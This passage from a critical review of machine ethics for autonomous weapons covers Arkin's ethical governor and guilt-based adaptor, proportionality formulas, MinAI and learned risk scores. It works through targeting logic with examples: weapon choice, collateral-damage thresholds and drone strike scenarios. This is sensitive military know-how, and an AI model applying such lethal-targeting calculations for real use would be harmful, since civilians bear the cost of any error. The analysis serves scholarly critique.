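The ethical governor takes its name from the device James Watt fitted to the steam engine to keep its speed within safe limits. Arkin's version sits between the robot's behavioural controller, which proposes actions, and the hardware that carries them out. If a proposed lethal action is in the set of ethically acceptable actions, the governor lets it through. Otherwise, the governor replaces it with an acceptable alternative or with no lethal action at all, and notifies the planning system and the operator. In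 the demonstrations, the controller proposes attacking every enemy it identifies, so all the restraint comes from the governor.

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner divide the governor's work into two processes. One of them, evidential reasoning, turns incoming data into logical assertions, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". Another assertion is that the robot has "discriminated" the target, meaning that it has identified the target with the level of certainty planners required before the mission. The governor posts the assertions to a shared memory and recomputes them each time the controller proposes an action.

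The other process applies constraints to those assertions. Each constraint is a small record that includes its type (prohibition or obligation), its origin, a plain-language description and a logical form that the program can evaluate. Prohibitions from the law of war stay in long-term memory, while those that apply only to the current mission go into short-term memory along with the obligations. The prohibition on attacking cultural property has this logical form:

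TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

The plain-language version of the cultural property rule forbids attacking cultural property, but the logical form forbids attacking a target near cultural property, which is broader. Someone also has to decide how near is too near. Translating even a simple legal rule into code therefore requires judgement, and the governor then applies the translator's judgement every time.

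Before the governor considers a target at all, the robot must have authority to use lethal force, military necessity must exist, and a person must have accepted responsibility. It then works through the remaining conditions in order. Let *D* mean that the robot has sufficiently discriminated the target, let *F*₁ to *F*ₘ be the active prohibitions and *O*₁ to *O*ₙ the active obligations, and let *R* mean that a search has found a way to attack with acceptable harm. The robot may fire only if:

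*D* ∧ ¬(*F*₁ ∨ … ∨ *F*ₘ) ∧ (*O*₁ ∨ … ∨ *O*ₙ) ∧ *R*

The governor blocks an attack if any prohibition applies, however many obligations favour it. At least one obligation must also apply, so a robot with no orders to engage will never fire. If a prohibition applies because the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor classifies the person as a non-combatant and signals friendly forces to take them prisoner.

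The requirement for an obligation is unusual, since the law permits attacks without requiring them. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue that permission alone is not enough for a machine. If every shot needs a written obligation, investigators can trace it to whoever wrote or approved that obligation. The requirement also prevents attacks that are lawful but that nobody asked for. However, it removes some discretion, because the governor has no further grounds for restraint once an obligation holds, no prohibition applies and the harm is acceptable. A soldier in the same situation could still hold fire as a matter of conscience.

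### Counting harm inside the rules

The governor estimates outcomes only after the target has passed the rules. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and checks every release position from which that weapon would work. It discards positions that would violate a prohibition. For each remaining position, it estimates "carnage", the designers' term for the total of structural damage and casualties among non-combatants, combatants and friendly forces, and it keeps the position with the lowest total. If that total is too high for the importance of the target, or if every position violates a prohibition, the governor repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon has an acceptable position, it blocks the attack.

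The following table sets what counts as too high. Military necessity here means the priority of the target, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage the governor will accept |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Arkin and his students call these values purely hypothetical, but the table shows how the legal question of whether harm is excessive can be replaced with a lookup. The table never allows less harm for a more important target. This is broadly consistent with Statman and colleagues' survey, in which officers accepted more deaths for a headquarters than for an airbase. However, levels 3 and 4 are identical, and level 5 permits even high collateral damage, with no upper limit. A person has to set the target's priority score and the boundaries between low, medium and high damage, and those choices contain most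 of the judgement that the law leaves to a commander. Later designers replaced the table with formulas, but someone still has to choose the values.

The search also may not find the least harmful attack. As written, the algorithm stops at the first weapon that has an acceptable position. A smaller weapon might cause less harm and still have a reasonable chance of success, but the algorithm checks it only if the bigger one has no acceptable position.

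Arkin and colleagues describe the design as a combination of deontological prohibitions, which hold whatever the consequences, and utilitarian counting. In Tolmeijer and colleagues' classification, this would be a mixed system in which duties dominate. No part of the design learns ethics from examples, and Arkin, Wagner and Duncan exclude from every ethical component the kinds of machine learning whose results people cannot inspect.

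### The cemetery

Both demonstrations ran in MissionLab, a simulator from Arkin's laboratory. A drone patrols a route that passes through two kill zones, areas where it is allowed to attack. It carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. The targets have a military necessity of 2.

In the first demonstration, the drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery, and its controller proposes an attack. The governor generates assertions that the target is in the kill zone, that it is a gathering of troops, that the drone has discriminated it and that it is near a cultural landmark. The last two satisfy the cultural-property rule, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason. It never estimates casualties, and it would also have blocked the attack if the target had a necessity of 5.

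The scenario is based on a September 2006 Associated Press report that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan treat that decision as correct. The governor therefore matches a human decision, but its designers knew that decision when they chose the case and the rules.

A similar case is a better test of whether the governor's rules match human reasons. If the same fighters held the same funeral in an open field, the cultural-property rule would no longer apply. The governor would move on to the obligations and the likely casualties, and might well approve the attack. An officer who had held fire because of the cemetery would agree that the cases differ, but one who had held fire because people were burying their dead would see no relevant difference. The published rules contain nothing that corresponds to the second officer's reason.

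### The convoy

In the second demonstration, the drone identifies an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the convoy as a target, and one obligation applies because the mission orders require the drone to engage enemy convoys. The governor then searches for a way to attack.

The designers gave the GBU-12 a 90 per cent chance of neutralising a small convoy, a radius of 500 feet for structural damage and a radius of 2,000 feet for non-combatant casualties. The governor rejects release positions that would damage the hospital because of an absolute prohibition. It also rejects those that would damage the flats. No rule protects the flats by name, but damage to a heavily populated building exceeds what the table permits at this level of necessity. The governor selects a position that spares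 both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. It approves the attack because their possible deaths fall within the permitted level of harm.

The hospital and the flats both survive, but only the hospital would have been protected whatever score a planner gave the convoy. At a score of 5, the table would no longer have ruled out damage to the flats, although the search for the lowest total would still have favoured sparing them. The score was also open to question, because the designers describe the necessity of the targets in the mission area as relatively low when they introduce the scenarios and as moderate when they discuss the convoy.

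The two demonstrations also treat protected places differently. As written, the cultural-property rule would stop an attack on fighters who were merely near a cemetery. The convoy is near a hospital, yet the governor allows the attack as long as the blast misses the building. There is no obvious legal reason to give the cemetery stronger protection. The difference seems to come from how the programmers wrote the two rules.

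A careful officer might have looked for another way to spare the taxi. By the designers' figures, a Hellfire endangers non-combatants only within 20 feet but has just a 20 per cent chance of neutralising the convoy. If the drone fired all four Hellfires and their chances were independent, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 59 per cent (1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59). An officer might or might not prefer this to a 90 per cent chance with the bomb, but the algorithm never compares the two because it finds an acceptable position for the bomb first. The search covers weapons, firing patterns and positions but not time, so it leaves out the option of waiting to see whether the taxi drives away.

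### What the two runs establish

The demonstrations show that the early prototype can apply ranked rules and a harm estimate to a scene, and can explain a refusal by naming the rule responsible. A designer can inspect the rules, change one and predict the effect, which would be much harder with a system that had learned its judgements from data.

The two simulated runs provide almost no evidence about reliability. The weapon values are invented, and the designers selected both cases. Even if the runs counted as independent trials, two successes out of two would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 78 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Nobody asked officers or lawyers to judge the same scenes, so the only human verdict to compare with the program's output is the one in the 2006 news report.

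The governor also receives a correct description of each scene, so it does not have to work out whether the people in the cemetery are fighters or whether anyone is in the taxi. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming accurate target discrimination, and that the technology of the time could not achieve it in most situations. They still expect machines to surpass people at this eventually, because machines process data faster, can carry more kinds of sensor, and can draw on a network of viewpoints that would overwhelm a person. They add that a robot unsure of its target could manoeuvre for a better look rather than shoot.

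These are reasonable grounds for expecting machines to get better at detecting objects, but weaker grounds for expecting them to recognise someone's legal status, which can depend on what the person intends to do. If the description of the person is wrong, even a perfectly applied rule gives the wrong result.

### The ethical adaptor

Arkin's architecture has a second component for cases in which an attack goes worse than expected. *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) uses a mathematical model of guilt to change a robot's later behaviour. Guilt is a number in this model, and Arkin and colleagues say that the robot does not feel anything.

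The formula comes from Smits and De Boeck, psychologists who in 2003 modelled the probability that a person would feel guilty in a given situation. The adaptor uses the same expression to calculate an amount of guilt instead of a probability. After each attack, the robot compares the actual damage of each type, *d*, with the governor's earlier estimate, *d̂*. If *d* − *d̂* exceeds a set threshold, the adaptor calculates:

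guilt = *a*(*β* − *θ*), where *β* = Σ *σ*ₖ*β*ₖ + *τ*

Each *β*ₖ measures one kind of harm, and *σ*ₖ is its weight. The robot's own guilt threshold is *θ*, and *τ* is an adjustment based on operator input. The factor *a* is 1 for missions of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. The adaptor adds the result to a running total, which can only rise during a mission unless an operator intervenes. Criticism from operators or other friendly personnel can also raise the total.

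As the total grows, the adaptor disables weapons, starting with the most destructive. When the total reaches a maximum, set to 100 in the published example, the adaptor disables all of them. The robot can continue reconnaissance, but it cannot fire again until people have reviewed the mission or an operator explicitly overrides the restriction.

In the example, an unmanned helicopter bombs an enemy unit and expects no civilian casualties or excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then find two dead non-combatants, and a nearby civilian building is badly damaged. The calculation sets *θ* and *τ* aside and uses these values:

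| Harm | Weight | Amount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| Non-combatant casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Non-combatant casualties beyond the permitted level | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Structural damage beyond the permitted level | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The amounts in the last two rows count steps on a damage scale rather than deaths or buildings. The contributions add up to 77, and multiplying by 0.75 for a mission of medium importance gives 57.75, which is enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter attacks its next target with Hellfires, kills more non-combatants than estimated, and reaches the maximum.

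The adaptor makes the robot more cautious after a bad surprise, and in the published example it stops the robot after two. Arkin and colleagues reasonably argue that this is better than having no such mechanism, but it is an odd model of human guilt. A friendly casualty has infinite weight, so a single one disables every weapon, while each civilian death in this example adds only 0.75 points unless the total exceeds the permitted level. The same strike would produce 77 points on an unimportant mission and 38.5 on an important one. The designers chose the weights arbitrarily and do not recommend them for real use, so those differences could change. The trigger responds only to harm beyond the estimate, and changing that would take a redesign. If the governor correctly predicts that an attack will kill the people in a taxi, their deaths do not trigger the robot's self-assessment, though many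 people would feel worse about deaths they had foreseen.

The adaptor also responds the same way whatever caused the error. Switching to a smaller weapon makes sense if the robot underestimated a blast, but if it mistook farmers for fighters, it will keep attacking farmers with smaller weapons until the total reaches 100. Arkin and colleagues planned another component that would analyze the causes after a mission and might add new prohibitions, but they had not built it when they described the example.

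### The responsibility advisor

The responsibility advisor deals with the people who deploy the robot. Philosophers such as Robert Sparrow have argued that using fully autonomous weapons is unethical because nobody could fairly be held responsible for their crimes. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan reply that designers can make responsibility explicit before a mission starts.

The prototype advisor checks that the operator has authority and looks up when they last trained. The operator selects a mission that a commander has already approved, then reads and accepts each obligation to use force, which is shown with accounts of relevant past events. The advisor then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. The operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor.

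The design also allows overrides during a mission. A single operator can immediately stop the robot from firing, but making it fire against the governor's ruling requires two authorised people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The operator first has to read an explanation of each rule the attack would break, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. The three designers base the override to fire on Michael Walzer's view that a commander may override the laws of war only in the face of imminent catastrophe, and must then bear the guilt. They don't want a robot to make that choice, and they suggest it may be wiser to leave this override out, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

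To test the advisor, an experimenter acted as a new user on two missions. For the cemetery mission, the advisor correctly displayed both the obligation to fire on the targets and the prohibition on firing near cultural property. For the other, based on a video in which a helicopter pilot is told to kill a wounded man, it displayed the rules on prisoners. The test showed that the software retrieves the right text, but further experiments were needed to find out whether operators who read it make better decisions. People who have to tick a series of boxes may stop reading them, and a typed name records who accepted the rules without showing that they understood them.

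With the advisor in place, most of the deliberation happens before the robot takes off. Lawyers and programmers translate the rules, commanders approve missions, planners set the thresholds and priorities, and the operator accepts the obligations. The governor then applies their decisions to situations they may not have anticipated.

### Arkin's later position

In a chapter for UNODA (2017), the UN's disarmament office, Arkin repeated his six reasons almost unchanged but acknowledged that ethical rules are usually abstract, contain terms that are open to interpretation, and often conflict in particular situations. He described ethical autonomy as still in the early stages of basic research and thought that its use in combat was "likely a decade or two away". By then, researchers had also adapted the governor for health care. A small robot uses rules from occupational therapy manuals to intervene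 when the relationship between a person with early Parkinson's disease and their caregiver starts to go wrong.

Arkin has opposed an immediate ban on autonomous weapons. In his IEEE Spectrum guest post, *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, he suggests that there may be a moral imperative to use them if they can reduce casualties. But in Communications of the ACM, he prefers a moratorium until researchers and lawyers have resolved the open questions, followed by careful and gradual introduction. He would limit the weapons to high-intensity wars between states and to specialised missions with "bounded morality", his term for needing a system to behave well only in the situations it was designed for. His examples are room clearing, countersniper operations and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. A closed perimeter is a good fit because almost anyone who crosses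 it has ignored a warning. Room clearing is much harder to bound, since a robot may find a fighter, a family and someone trying to surrender in the same room.

Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he had little or no feedback from the US Defense Department and did not know whether it would ever use the architecture. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, a later defence of his position, concedes that some of the design is dated and urges readers to focus on his main point, that autonomous weapons need only outperform the average soldier. On that view, the case for such weapons depends on a direct comparison with soldiers, which Arkin's project did not attempt.

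## How do later hybrids weigh civilian harm against military advantage?

Arkin's governor looked up the acceptable level of harm in a five-row table. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, 2022) proposes formulas instead. It outlines a targeting system that estimates harm and advantage from data, then applies explicit legal tests to the estimates. *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) revises the design.

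Their design uses machine learning to describe the situation, because battlefields are too varied and change too quickly for hand-written descriptions. It then applies rules to judge the situation, because the law expects people to be able to explain why they approved an attack.

### From estimates to a ranked list

The data-driven half of the system starts by listing the available decisions, each a combination of target, weapon, ammunition and delivery method. It predicts the possible results of each decision, with their probabilities, and scores every result on two main values, military advantage and civilian welfare. Military advantage combines narrower values such as ground gained and disruption of enemy activity. Zurek and three other researchers had listed these in *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022).

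The scores could come from a formula that uses the weapon's characteristics and the number of people nearby. Alternatively, people could score many possible results, and a regression model could learn from these to score new ones.

The rule-based half then applies its tests to the scores. Three tests compare harm with advantage. Others discard decisions that would break a weapons treaty or miss the commander's goals, which are minimum scores on chosen values. A separate filter removes unlawful targets beforehand, but Zurek and colleagues assume that a working filter exists. The system ranks the decisions that pass every test by expected military advantage.

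The modules can work separately. A commander could use the proportionality test alone for advice, or give an autonomous weapon the whole sequence. The ranking does not include the option of declining a lawful attack, a kind of restraint that *Programmed to Obey* (2025) treats as central to regulating warfare.

### The three tests

Let *IH* be the incidental harm expected from an attack, *MA* the expected military advantage, and *x* and *y* two possible attacks.

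When a commander can choose between targets that offer a similar advantage, Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I requires the one that endangers civilians least. In symbols:

If *MA*ₓ ≈ *MA*ᵧ and *IH*ₓ < *IH*ᵧ, choose *x*.

If the armed group keeps equal numbers of rockets in a warehouse on the edge of town and in a barn in open country, the test selects the barn.

The proportionality test classes an attack as lawful if its harm is small enough relative to its advantage:

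*IH*ₓ / *MA*ₓ ≤ *p*

The threshold *p* is the most harm the system will accept for each unit of advantage.

The last test represents the duty to minimise harm. It prefers the attack with the lowest ratio, meaning attack *y* if, for every other available attack *x*:

*IH*ᵧ / *MA*ᵧ < *IH*ₓ / *MA*ₓ

These formulas are easy to read, so their flaws are easy to find. The 2022 version of the target-choice test does not define "≈". The 2023 version replaces it with an equals sign, so advantages of 10 and 9.99 would not count as similar and the test would almost never apply. A designer would have to decide how close two advantages must be to count as similar, and that decision would determine how often the rule protected anyone.

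The 2023 proportionality formula has a more serious problem. It replaces harm with a score for civilian welfare, *Civ*, which falls as harm rises, and an attack passes if *MA* ≤ *p* × *Civ*. If two attacks would harm civilians equally, a program using this formula could approve the one with little military value and reject the one with more, which reverses the legal test. Reversing the inequality would not fix it, because attacks that spared more civilians would then be harder to approve. Requiring *MA* × *Civ* to exceed some minimum would restore the 2022 rule. The printed version is probably a slip.

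### An attack that harms one more person

Suppose that *p* is 0.5, that harm is counted in people, and that a commander has two ways to attack the warehouse.

| Attack | Harm | Advantage | Harm ÷ advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 0.40 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |

Both attacks pass the proportionality test. The minimisation test picks A because its ratio is lower, although A harms one more person than B.

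The duty of precautions only partly supports this choice, because it requires commanders to minimise harm as far as is feasible, not harm per unit of advantage. Kwik and colleagues justify the ratio by pointing out that "feasible" allows commanders to consider the success of the operation. If a precaution would reduce the advantage too much, they may choose a more reasonable option. That could make A lawful but not mandatory, whereas the formula would always reject B.

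A careful commander would ask whether B is enough. If an attack worth 7 would stop the rocket fire, B achieves the objective with fewer casualties, and the extra advantage from A may not justify harming another person. If stopping the rockets takes an attack worth at least 8, B fails, leaving only A. The framework can already distinguish these situations because the commander's goals are minimum scores. A better rule might first discard attacks that miss the goals or exceed *p*, then choose the least harmful of the rest. This rule would sometimes be too strict, giving up a large advantage to avoid a very slight harm, but it would be closer to the wording of the duty.

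The ratio also doesn't account for scale. An attack that harms 40 people for an advantage of 100 scores the same as A. The threshold *p* therefore sets no upper limit on casualties, much like the highest level in Arkin's table. The 2023 version allows a commander to set a limit by including a minimum score for civilian welfare among the goals, but it doesn't require this.

The way the tests combine creates another problem. An attack C might have a harm of 1, an advantage of 5 and a ratio of 0.20, while the commander's goal is an advantage of at least 7. A and B would then fail the minimisation test because C has the lowest ratio, and C would fail the goals test. The system would report that no lawful attack can meet the commander's goals, even though A and B both meet them and are proportionate. Running the goals test first would avoid this. The current order makes the system more likely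 to hold fire, but it would mislead a commander who used the system as an adviser. The minimisation test also makes the final ranking almost redundant, because only attacks tied for the lowest ratio can reach it.

### No common scale

All these calculations depend on scores that nobody knows how to assign. If the annotators had given B an advantage of 8 instead of 7, its ratio would have been 0.375 and the system would have picked B. The choice between harming three people and harming four therefore depends on one point on a scale with no natural unit.

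Military commanders do not normally express advantage as a number. Kwik and colleagues acknowledge this and note that lawyers often describe these assessments as qualitative and subjective. They treat this as a reason to allow less transparent scoring methods, since the law doesn't prescribe how a commander should assess advantage. However, the scores determine the outcome of every later test. An investigator could see that an attack passed at 0.40 but have no way to find out why its advantage was scored as 10.

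Civilian harm is easier to count than military advantage, but different kinds of harm are hard to compare. Zurek and colleagues observe that any commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten. They are less sure whether a farmer's death is less grave than a health worker's, or whether destroying a museum and its art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, also counts damage to infrastructure that provides essential services. A designer therefore has to put deaths, injuries, and damage to art and water supplies on one scale before comparing any of them with military advantage.

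The threshold *p* is the coefficient that Statman and colleagues hoped experts would supply. If *p* were 0.41 instead of 0.5, the system would class A as lawful and B as unlawful, even though B harms fewer people. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would have concluded in the circumstances, and Zurek and colleagues accept that equally reasonable commanders might disagree about the same strike. A system with a single value of *p* would permit only one of their conclusions.

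Neither version of the framework specifies who should set *p*. The commander sets the goals, but the scores might come from annotators who labelled training examples years before the attack. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Proportionality*, the people who act are responsible for the assessment and must make it beforehand. Zurek and colleagues agree that a commander who delegates the tests remains legally responsible for the attack. They leave open whether the annotators' indirect influence amounts to human control, but that would be hard to argue if the commander cannot tell what the annotators' scores meant.

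### Averages and unlikely disasters

The 2023 version handles uncertainty by averaging. For each decision *d* in situation *s*, it multiplies the score of each possible result *r* by the probability of that result and adds up the products:

expected score = Σ P(*r* | *s*, *d*) × score(*r*)

The formula cannot distinguish an attack that is certain to kill four people from one with a 4 per cent chance of killing 100, because both have an expected toll of four deaths. Many people would want to treat them differently, perhaps by investigating further before accepting the gamble.

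The design also lets the system leave out results that have no reasonable chance of occurring. If a designer set the cut-off at 5 per cent, the system would ignore the possible 100 deaths and record an expected toll of zero. A cut-off based on probability alone is poorly suited to weapons because their worst results may be both unlikely and enormous. It would be safer to multiply the probability by the harm before deciding what to leave out.

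### What the designers claim

Kwik and colleagues describe their aim as exploratory. They want to show that, "purely from a programming perspective, such a task can be undertaken", and they make no claim about how to build particular modules or whether the complete system is feasible. They leave out ethical and political considerations, which each military could add to the legal minimum. Neither version works through a targeting scenario.

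The group's *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) presents a formal model and an experimental verification of the system that controls legal compliance. But Zurek and colleagues say the main difficulty is scoring decisions for harm and advantage, which they call the most controversial element of their approach. Verifying that a program compares 0.40 with 0.5 correctly does not show that 0.40 was the right number.

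Critics think using numbers could also change how people reason. HCSS (2025), a research institute in The Hague, warns that decision-support tools may reduce proportionality to numerical computation and sideline ethical deliberation. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* traces this reliance on quantification to the Vietnam War and argues that relying too much on computer models could make civilian harm seem normal. But *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* argues that proportionality and AI decision support have a similar structure because both build on cost-benefit analysis. If so, the formulas make explicit a way of thinking that was already part of proportionality.

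Both views have some merit. Militaries already use software to estimate collateral damage, and few people would want a commander to act without an estimate of how many civilians were in a building. Advantage and *p* differ from such estimates because no later inspection of the site could show that an advantage of 10 was correct. If a display gave only the estimated harm, the commander would still have to decide whether it was excessive. A display that showed "0.40, lawful" would make it easier to skip that decision.

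### Minimally-just AI

Another approach is to keep the weighing out of the machine. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose "minimally-just AI", or MinAI, for weapons whose targets people have already chosen. The weapon has a short, hard-coded list of things it must not attack: protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites, and people who are surrendering or otherwise hors de combat. If it unexpectedly detects one of these in the target area, it abandons the attack and logs the event. The design is a hybrid in a narrow sense, since it would apply fixed prohibitions to what a learned detector finds.

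Galliott and Scholz contrast this with "MaxAI", which is meant to work out everything that is ethically permissible, and they regard Arkin's governor as its most advanced prototype. They argue that such complex machine reasoning is more likely to introduce fatal errors, especially when interests conflict. A MinAI weapon would also keep decisions closer to the people responsible for them and could use existing technology.

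The system's main attraction is that it can only veto a strike, so if the detector misses a red cross, the result is the same as with an ordinary missile. The drawbacks are false alarms and planners who check less carefully because they trust the weapon to stop itself.

The word "unexpectedly" matters because the weapon will attack a building marked with a red cross if planners have told it to expect the symbol. They might do so after concluding that the enemy painted the cross on an ammunition store to protect it. This makes it harder for the enemy to shield targets this way, but if the planners are wrong and the building is a clinic, the weapon will still attack it.

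Enemies could also try to fool the detector. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which researchers altered stop signs so that an image classifier misclassified every one as a 45 mph speed sign. Other researchers tested the same signs on a system that located each sign before classifying it, and it made no errors. Galliott and Scholz attribute the difference to the first team cropping the images by hand, which skipped the step of finding the sign. They propose sharing code and images of protected symbols worldwide so that more people can test and strengthen the detectors. They acknowledge that more research is needed, and their article argues for MinAI but does not test a weapon that uses it.

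The design leaves out most of the judgements that proportionality and precautions require. The family who get out of a van at the warehouse carry no protected symbol and aren't surrendering, so nothing on the list would stop the attack. In Arkin's convoy scenario, a MinAI weapon would protect the hospital but have no rule for the taxi or the block of flats. It could not compare attacks A and B or suggest a smaller bomb. People would have to make these judgements before launch, and the weapon could not revise them if civilians arrived afterwards. MinAI may well be the safer design, but it approximates human judgement only where the law has already settled the answer.

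### Learned risk scores

Some recent governors put the learned component closer to the moral verdict. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes one for robotic manipulation, not combat. It combines a neural network with explicit rules (hence "neuro-symbolic"). The governor reads a written description of a robot arm's task and decides whether the arm should carry it out or move to a safe position.

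The neural network is a small language model called DistilBERT. The researchers trained it further on a section of the ETHICS dataset, a collection of short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. For each task, it gives a probability that the action is unsafe, *p*ᵤ, and a probability that it is acceptable. The governor combines them into a risk score:

*R* = 0.6 *p*ᵤ + 0.2 (1 − the larger probability) + 0.2 (variance of the two probabilities)

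If *R* is below a preset threshold, the arm proceeds. The researchers chose the weights empirically and intended the last two terms to make the governor sensitive to uncertainty.

With only two classes, however, those terms don't change the robot's decisions. The formula implies that *R* always rises with *p*ᵤ, so any threshold on *R* produces the same decisions as some threshold on *p*ᵤ alone. The variance term also adds risk to confident predictions, including predictions that an action is safe, because the variance is highest when the network's prediction is most confident.

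The network's verdicts were also unreliable. Its results on 2,782 descriptions were as follows.

| Correct label | Classified as acceptable | Classified as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 1,173 | 324 |
| Unsafe | 419 | 866 |

The governor's overall accuracy was about 73 per cent. It missed about a third of the unsafe actions (419 of 1,285) and wrongly flagged about a fifth of the acceptable ones. The researchers call it a conservative safety filter, which should make more false alarms than misses, but it did the opposite. The network had also memorised much of its training data, since its error measure fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05 on those examples while it rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on validation examples.

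A lower threshold would catch more unsafe actions and produce more false alarms. It would not enable the governor to make legal judgements, because the published algorithm has a single threshold and no separate rules about obligations. The researchers also say that a dataset of written examples may miss cultural differences and how people behave in real settings. For a weapon, the result is mainly a warning about the order in which a hybrid combines its parts. If a learned moral score comes first and the only rule is a cut-off, any scoring error that crosses the cut-off becomes an error in the decision. Kwik and colleagues would at least apply separate legal tests to their scores.

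### "Mechanical conscience" and accumulated harm

*Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) addresses how a series of acceptable decisions can add up to an unacceptable result, a problem that tests for individual attacks leave out. It cites Arkin's governor and the neuro-symbolic governor as predecessors, but its framework is general and was not designed for weapons.

Each norm *i* has a function *φ*ᵢ that is zero or positive when an action satisfies the norm and negative when the action breaks it. The total violation is the weighted sum of the shortfalls:

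*Ψ* = Σ *α*ᵢ max(0, −*φ*ᵢ)

A filter then replaces the proposed action, *u*₀, with the action *u* that minimises:

(distance from *u* to *u*₀)² + *η* *Ψ*(*u*)

The filter therefore stays close to the original plan while reducing violations, and *η* sets how strongly it corrects. The designers can add a penalty when the system is unsure whether an action is acceptable. They also keep a running total of violations, which they call "mechanical guilt". This total counts every violation, whereas Arkin's ethical adaptor counted harm beyond the governor's estimate. With the usual discounting, though, a violation late in a mission adds less to the total than the same violation at the start.

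Batzorig and colleagues say that the filter changes the original action only as much as it must to make it acceptable, but the formula can stop before the action becomes acceptable. Suppose the proposed action has a value of 10, a norm with a weight of 1 allows at most 4, and *η* is 6. The filter settles on 7, which still breaks the norm, because moving further would increase the penalty for changing the action by more than it reduced the penalty for breaking the norm. It reaches 4 only if *η* is at least 12. Partial compliance may be acceptable for a norm such as keeping a polite distance, but not for a ban on attacking people who have surrendered. A combat system would need absolute prohibitions outside the formula, as Arkin's governor has.

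In one simulation, four agents moved towards separate goals in a shared space. Without the filter, they came too close to each other in 18.7 per cent of time steps. Applying the filter to each agent separately reduced the rate only to 17.9 per cent. Adding norms for each pair of agents reduced it to 3.1 per cent, and a further norm for the whole group reduced it to 2.4 per cent. The share of tasks completed fell from 96.4 to 91.5 per cent.

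The simulation is simple, and the researchers have not yet compared their method directly with ethical governors or other established safety methods. Still, it illustrates a gap in the Dutch framework. Ten attacks like A, each with a ratio of 0.40, would all pass at *p* = 0.5 and together harm 40 people, perhaps in the same neighbourhood. The legal tests would assess each attack separately, but an officer who had approved the first nine might hesitate over the tenth.

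Mechanical conscience could keep count of that harm, but it assumes that designers can specify the norms in advance. Batzorig and colleagues acknowledge that real norms may be implicit, disputed or changing, and suggest learning them from human feedback. A designer could write proportionality as one of their functions, *φ* = *p* × *MA* − *IH*, which scores A at 1 and B at 0.5 when *p* is 0.5. The designer would still have to choose *p* and find a unit for military advantage.

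## How closely have models matched human judgement in military tests?

The formulas for weighing civilian harm against military advantage need numbers that their designers had to make up. In *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making*, Reed, Petty and colleagues (2016) instead got their numbers by surveying people. Their model is a hybrid because it starts from written principles and learns how much weight to give each one. They then compared its verdicts directly with those of military and academic experts. Several later tests use language models, which would supply only the learned part of a hybrid. Some of these tests score the models against the law or against one another rather than against people.

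### A model fitted to expert opinion

The Relative Ethical Violation (REV) model compares two courses of action on four principles: avoiding harm to civilians, military necessity, proportionality and a reasonable prospect of success. Reed and colleagues chose these principles by looking for overlap between the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties, a standard list from medical ethics, a US guide to the law of armed conflict and the Catholic Catechism's account of just war. Their version of proportionality compares the damage from a military action with the damage from the aggression it responds to, whereas the legal test weighs civilian harm against military advantage.

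Let *v*ⱼ be how far an action violates principle *j*, and let *w*ⱼ be the weight of that principle. The action's total violation is:

*V* = Σ *w*ⱼ*v*ⱼ

The model recommends the action with the lower total. (As printed, the rule would recommend the higher total, but this is presumably a slip.)

To find the weights, Reed and colleagues wrote six scenarios that each force a choice between two of the principles. In one, soldiers from a country called Purple have occupied a village in a province that Green controls. A ground assault would retake the village but cause about 700 civilian casualties. An air strike on a Purple base across the border would also force the soldiers out. It would cause no civilian casualties but about 5,000 combatant casualties, and it could escalate a conflict between two nuclear powers. Respondents rated one action as clearly or somewhat ethically preferable, or said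 that neither was. The 141 respondents included 51 people with military training or experience and 35 with expertise in the humanities or related work. On average, they took about 17.5 minutes to complete all six scenarios.

Two raters agreed on a scenario if they preferred the same action or if neither had a preference. With *C* agreements and *D* disagreements, the measure of agreement was:

γ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

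γ runs from −1 to 1, and zero means equal numbers of agreements and disagreements. Reed and colleagues split the 86 experts into random halves 1,000 times, and each time compared one half with the other half and with everyone else. The last column below gives γ as the share of comparisons in agreement.

| Compared with the experts | γ | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| REV with fitted weights | −0.065 | 46.8% |
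| Earlier model based on consequences | −0.244 | 37.8% |
| Military experts | −0.246 | 37.7% |
| Non-experts | −0.259 | 37.1% |
| Humanities experts | −0.260 | 37.0% |
| Random answers | −0.273 | 36.4% |
| REV counting only harm to civilians | −0.378 | 31.1% |
| REV with equal weights | −0.644 | 17.8% |

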